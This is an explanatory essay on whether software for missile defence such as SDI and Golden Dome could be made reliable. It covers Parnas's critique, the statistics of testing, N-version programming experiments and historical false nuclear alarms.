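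Mathematical proofs can show that a program matches its specification. But the proofs Parnas had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and nobody could write a trustworthy specification for missile defence. Better programming methods helped, but he had seen their limits himself. In 1977 the US Navy had asked him to show the methods' value by rewriting one real-time program. He expected the work to take two to four years, but it was still going on in 1985.

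Parnas's argument depends partly on what the defence was for. Adams explains that Parnas took Reagan literally and thought the system had to make nuclear weapons obsolete. Danny Cohen, who chaired the Eastport group, regarded any progress towards a missile defence as a major accomplishment. His group wanted enough interceptions to make Soviet planners doubt that an attack would succeed, and did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect. Ordinary errors matter less to such a defence, because it can miss many warheads and still serve its purpose, but an error that disabled most of the system at once would defeat it.

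### How many tests would be enough

Statistics can show how much evidence a series of successful tests provides. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) starts from the chance that a program fails at least once in n independent tests. If the program fails on a fraction p of attacks, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that it passes every test is (1 − p)ⁿ.

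Suppose the Pentagon wants 95% confidence that the system would fail in no more than 1% of attacks. It needs enough tests that a system with a 1% failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. The chance of passing n tests is 0.99ⁿ, so the Pentagon needs at least 299 tests to bring it down to 5%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed without a single failure | Time at one test a month |
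|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 5 months |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | About 2½ years |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | About 25 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 250 years |

The count applies to one fixed version of the program. If the system fails a test and engineers correct it, they have a new program and must start the count again. Statisticians have tried to save time by predicting reliability from how failures decline as programmers remove errors. Butler and Finelli show that this saves far too little time when the target is one failure in a billion hours, as it is for some aircraft systems.

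Missile defence has an easier reliability target. A defence that failed in one attack out of ten would still worry an attacker, and the 29 tests needed to demonstrate that rate are not an unreasonable number. But each test has to resemble a real attack, and without realistic tests the formula gives no upper limit on the failure rate.

Commander James Offutt, an official in the SDI office, thought simulation could fill the gap. *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985) quotes him as promising a "realistic testing program" based on computer simulations. The Heritage Foundation added that a program cannot distinguish a simulator's inputs from those of a real attack. This is a good point, and 2,995 simulated battles would be quite practical, but they would be evidence only about the kinds of attack the simulator's designers had thought of.

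Borning gives an example of what designers can leave out. On 5 October 1960 the American warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty. A radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon, which nobody had considered when specifying the system. The same people would probably have left the moon out of a simulator too.

### McCarthy and the telephone network

John McCarthy of Stanford University, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, thought Parnas and his allies were presenting a political opinion as a scientific finding. McCarthy (1985) wrote in a letter that July that they had "no basis in computer science" for predicting failure. In a draft, *Statement on SDI* (1985), he added that no principle of computer science limits how many lines of correct code people can write. He argued that some large projects had failed and others had succeeded,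 depending on planning, management and money.

McCarthy's main example was AT&T's program for electronic telephone switching. It had 50 million lines, at least five times the estimate for SDI, and 14,000 connections between its nodes, compared with an estimated 4,500 for SDI. He said it had worked well from the moment AT&T turned it on, without a test in "battle". He suggested that SDI's engineers could prove parts of their program correct and simulate battles more demanding than any real attack.

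Parnas argued from experience that no one could be confident a program of this size would be reliable. McCarthy was right that no theorem rules out a reliable one, but Parnas had not claimed that any did.

The telephone example is weaker than it looks, because Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found in 1988 that the long-distance system had become highly dependable only after extensive use and modification. The Heritage Foundation quotes this finding, although it was defending SDI. Even if McCarthy was right about the first day, telephone engineers knew what a call was like, could watch millions of them and could repair faults afterwards, and callers were not trying to defeat the network.

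The Heritage Foundation cited an example closer to missile defence, an SDI experiment called Delta 180 that tracked a rocket in space and destroyed it by collision in September 1986. Its software had about a million lines, took six months to write and worked perfectly the first time. This disproves the claim by the MIT researcher Herbert Lin, quoted by Mohr, that "no program works the first time". But the experimenters supplied the target themselves, and by the reasoning in the table, one success cannot rule out even a high failure rate.

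### A looser design

In its reply, the Eastport Study Group accepted a large part of Parnas's case, that software faced fairly inflexible limits of complexity and reliability. But it thought engineers could develop adequate software within several years if they designed the whole defence to make the programming easier. The contractors it heard from had instead chosen the sensors and weapons first and treated the controlling software as an extra that would account for less than 5% of the cost.

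The panel proposed dividing the satellites into battle groups that would act largely on their own, under a central command that kept its authority and an overall view. Neighbouring satellites would still combine their observations to locate a target, but the system would not need a complete and perfectly consistent record of every object. Two battle groups might waste shots by firing at the same missile. The panel estimated that tight coordination would improve performance by only about 20%, so extra weapons could make up for the lack of it.

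The panel also offered looser coordination as an answer to the testing problem. It admitted that nobody could test a full defence without a war, but pointed out that nobody had tested a full nuclear attack either. Planners trust their missiles because one missile's failure does not normally cause another's. If a type of missile hits its target in 16 tests out of 20, they can expect about 80 hits from 100. If battle groups were equally independent, tests of a few could predict the performance of all. The Heritage Foundation accused critics of a double standard for demanding more of a defence than of the missiles.

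The proposal for independent battle stations is the strongest reply to Parnas, because it changes the system instead of relying on better programmers. Its weak point is the assumption that the stations would fail independently. Suppose each of 100 stations cannot cope with one type of attack in ten. If the stations have different weaknesses, about 90 of them will work in any attack. If they all run the same program, all 100 will fail in one attack out of ten. Both arrangements average 90 working stations, but only the first gives a dependable defence.

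Borning raised two other objections, drawing on Parnas's later work. A station that could fight alone would need nearly all the functions of the whole system, so its program would still be complex and could not be tested realistically. The stations would also affect one another even without exchanging messages. When one destroyed a warhead, for example, the debris and radiation might interfere with another's sensors.

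### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

Engineers could try to avoid shared errors by giving the stations different programs, or by running several programs in each station and letting the majority decide. The second method, called N-version programming, relies on separate teams making different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption on a small anti-missile problem.

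Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to determine from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and agreed not to discuss the task. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared their answers with those of another program, which had already been run on several million tests.

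The programs were very reliable individually. Of the 27, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed, and the other four were right on more than 99%. But they failed together far more often than they would have by chance, and on some tests eight failed at once. If all 27 had failed independently on 1% of tests, a higher rate than any of them had, the chance of eight failing together at least once in a million tests would have been about 1 in 5,000. The engineer Ganssle quotes the paper's conclusion that independence can be rejected at the 99% confidence level.

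Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places without copying each other. When they asked the students which parts had been most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar.

The calculated safety of a system that runs several programs in parallel depends heavily on whether they fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that each fail once in a million runs, with a majority vote deciding the output. If the failures are independent, the vote goes wrong about three times in a trillion. If the programs always fail together, it goes wrong once in a million, so the extra programs add no protection. To find out which case is closer to the truth, engineers would have to measure extremely rare joint failures, which takes as much testing as the method was supposed to save.

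The experiment has limits, since most of the programmers were students with only a few months of work experience and the problem was much smaller than SDI. Supporters of N-version programming attacked it, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of making inaccurate statements. The experiment also doesn't show that a second program is useless. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its wing flaps and disconnected the system if they disagreed, since the pilots could land without it. Swedish railways turned the signals red when their programs disagreed. Missile defence has no equivalent safe response, because a system that switches itself off during an attack has failed.

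Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment again with writing several versions of a program, because language models have made programs much cheaper to produce. The versions can still share errors, and all of them will follow any mistake in the specification.

### What people did about false warnings

An automatic defence would have depended on warning systems that had already given false alarms of attack. Borning examined the American cases and asked why none had led to disaster.

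On 9 November 1979 someone at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado ran a test tape of a simulated attack on a computer that was connected to the live warning system by mistake. The alert lasted six minutes, and ten fighter aircraft took off. A person had caused the false alarm, and a procedure protected the country by requiring a separate system, such as radar, to confirm an attack before anyone retaliated.

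On 3 June 1980, duty officers had to judge whether a missile warning was real. Just before half past one in the morning, screens at the bomber headquarters in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, then more. About 100 B-52 crews received orders to start their engines, and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii. But NORAD had no sign of an attack, the number of missiles displayed followed no sensible pattern, and screens at different command posts showed different things. The duty officers conferred and cancelled the alert after 3 minutes and 12 seconds.

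A single faulty chip caused the false alert. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the same format as an attack warning, with a zero for the number of missiles. The chip replaced the zeros with random digits. A standard error check would have caught this, so the officers were making up for poor design. The fault produced another alert three days later because NORAD had left the equipment running to find the cause.

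Soviet systems had similar failures, though Borning could not establish this. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust.

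Petrov's judgement mattered more than anyone's in the American cases, because he had less to go on. He later said he doubted the alarm because a real attack would hardly begin with only five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and radar had not confirmed the launches. He also said he was far from certain. His superiors might have reached the same conclusion without him, so nobody can know whether he prevented a war. The alarm came less than four weeks after Soviet forces shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, when relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were very tense.

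People could correct the false warnings in 1980 and 1983 because they had some information that did not come from the faulty equipment, and a few minutes to think. SDI's boost-phase defence would have left less time. Borning allows 90 seconds for the system to act, and the officers in 1980 took more than twice that long.

Supporters replied that a false activation would do little harm. According to the Heritage Foundation, stray interceptors would burn up in the atmosphere, and space lasers could not do much damage on the ground. The Eastport group added that new sensors might give leaders earlier warning and therefore more time. Borning agreed that firing a defensive weapon by mistake was less serious than launching a nuclear missile. But he worried that the other side might mistake the activity for an attack and put its own forces on alert.

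Borning also worried that people judge worse under pressure. During the Suez crisis in November 1956, American commanders in Europe received four alarming reports on one night, including unidentified jets over Turkey and Soviet fighters over Syria. The jets turned out to be swans, and the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, but each report made the others more believable. SDI's director, James Abrahamson, had suggested automating important parts of the defence only during a crisis, to avoid accidents in peacetime, but Borning pointed out that a crisis is the worst time for an accidental activation.

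Borning found the same overconfidence in a proposal to launch nuclear missiles on data from satellite sensors alone. The physicist Richard Garwin had calculated that random radio noise was extraordinarily unlikely to imitate the secret launch code. Borning accepted the arithmetic but called it misleading because it ignored the other ways a launch could go wrong. AECL had made a similar mistake when it left software errors out of its hazard analysis.

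In 1987, Borning was more worried that nuclear war would come from a combination of international crisis, mutual alerts, bad design and human mistakes than from a computer error alone. His analysis supports keeping a person in the decision only if that person has time and independent evidence. An officer with 55 seconds and a single screen could do little except trust the computer or refuse to.

### Golden Dome

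The United States never built the SDI system, but in January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a new national missile defence, later named Golden Dome, with interceptors in space that would hit missiles during the boost phase. The plan raises most of the same questions as in 1985, although much of the public argument has been about its cost and the number of interceptors it would need. Computers are much faster now, but a rocket still burns for only a few minutes. Engineers also have evidence from decades of interception tests and from smaller defences used in war, which Parnas did not have. That evidence covers far smaller attacks, so a large one with unfamiliar decoys would still be the system's first realistic test.
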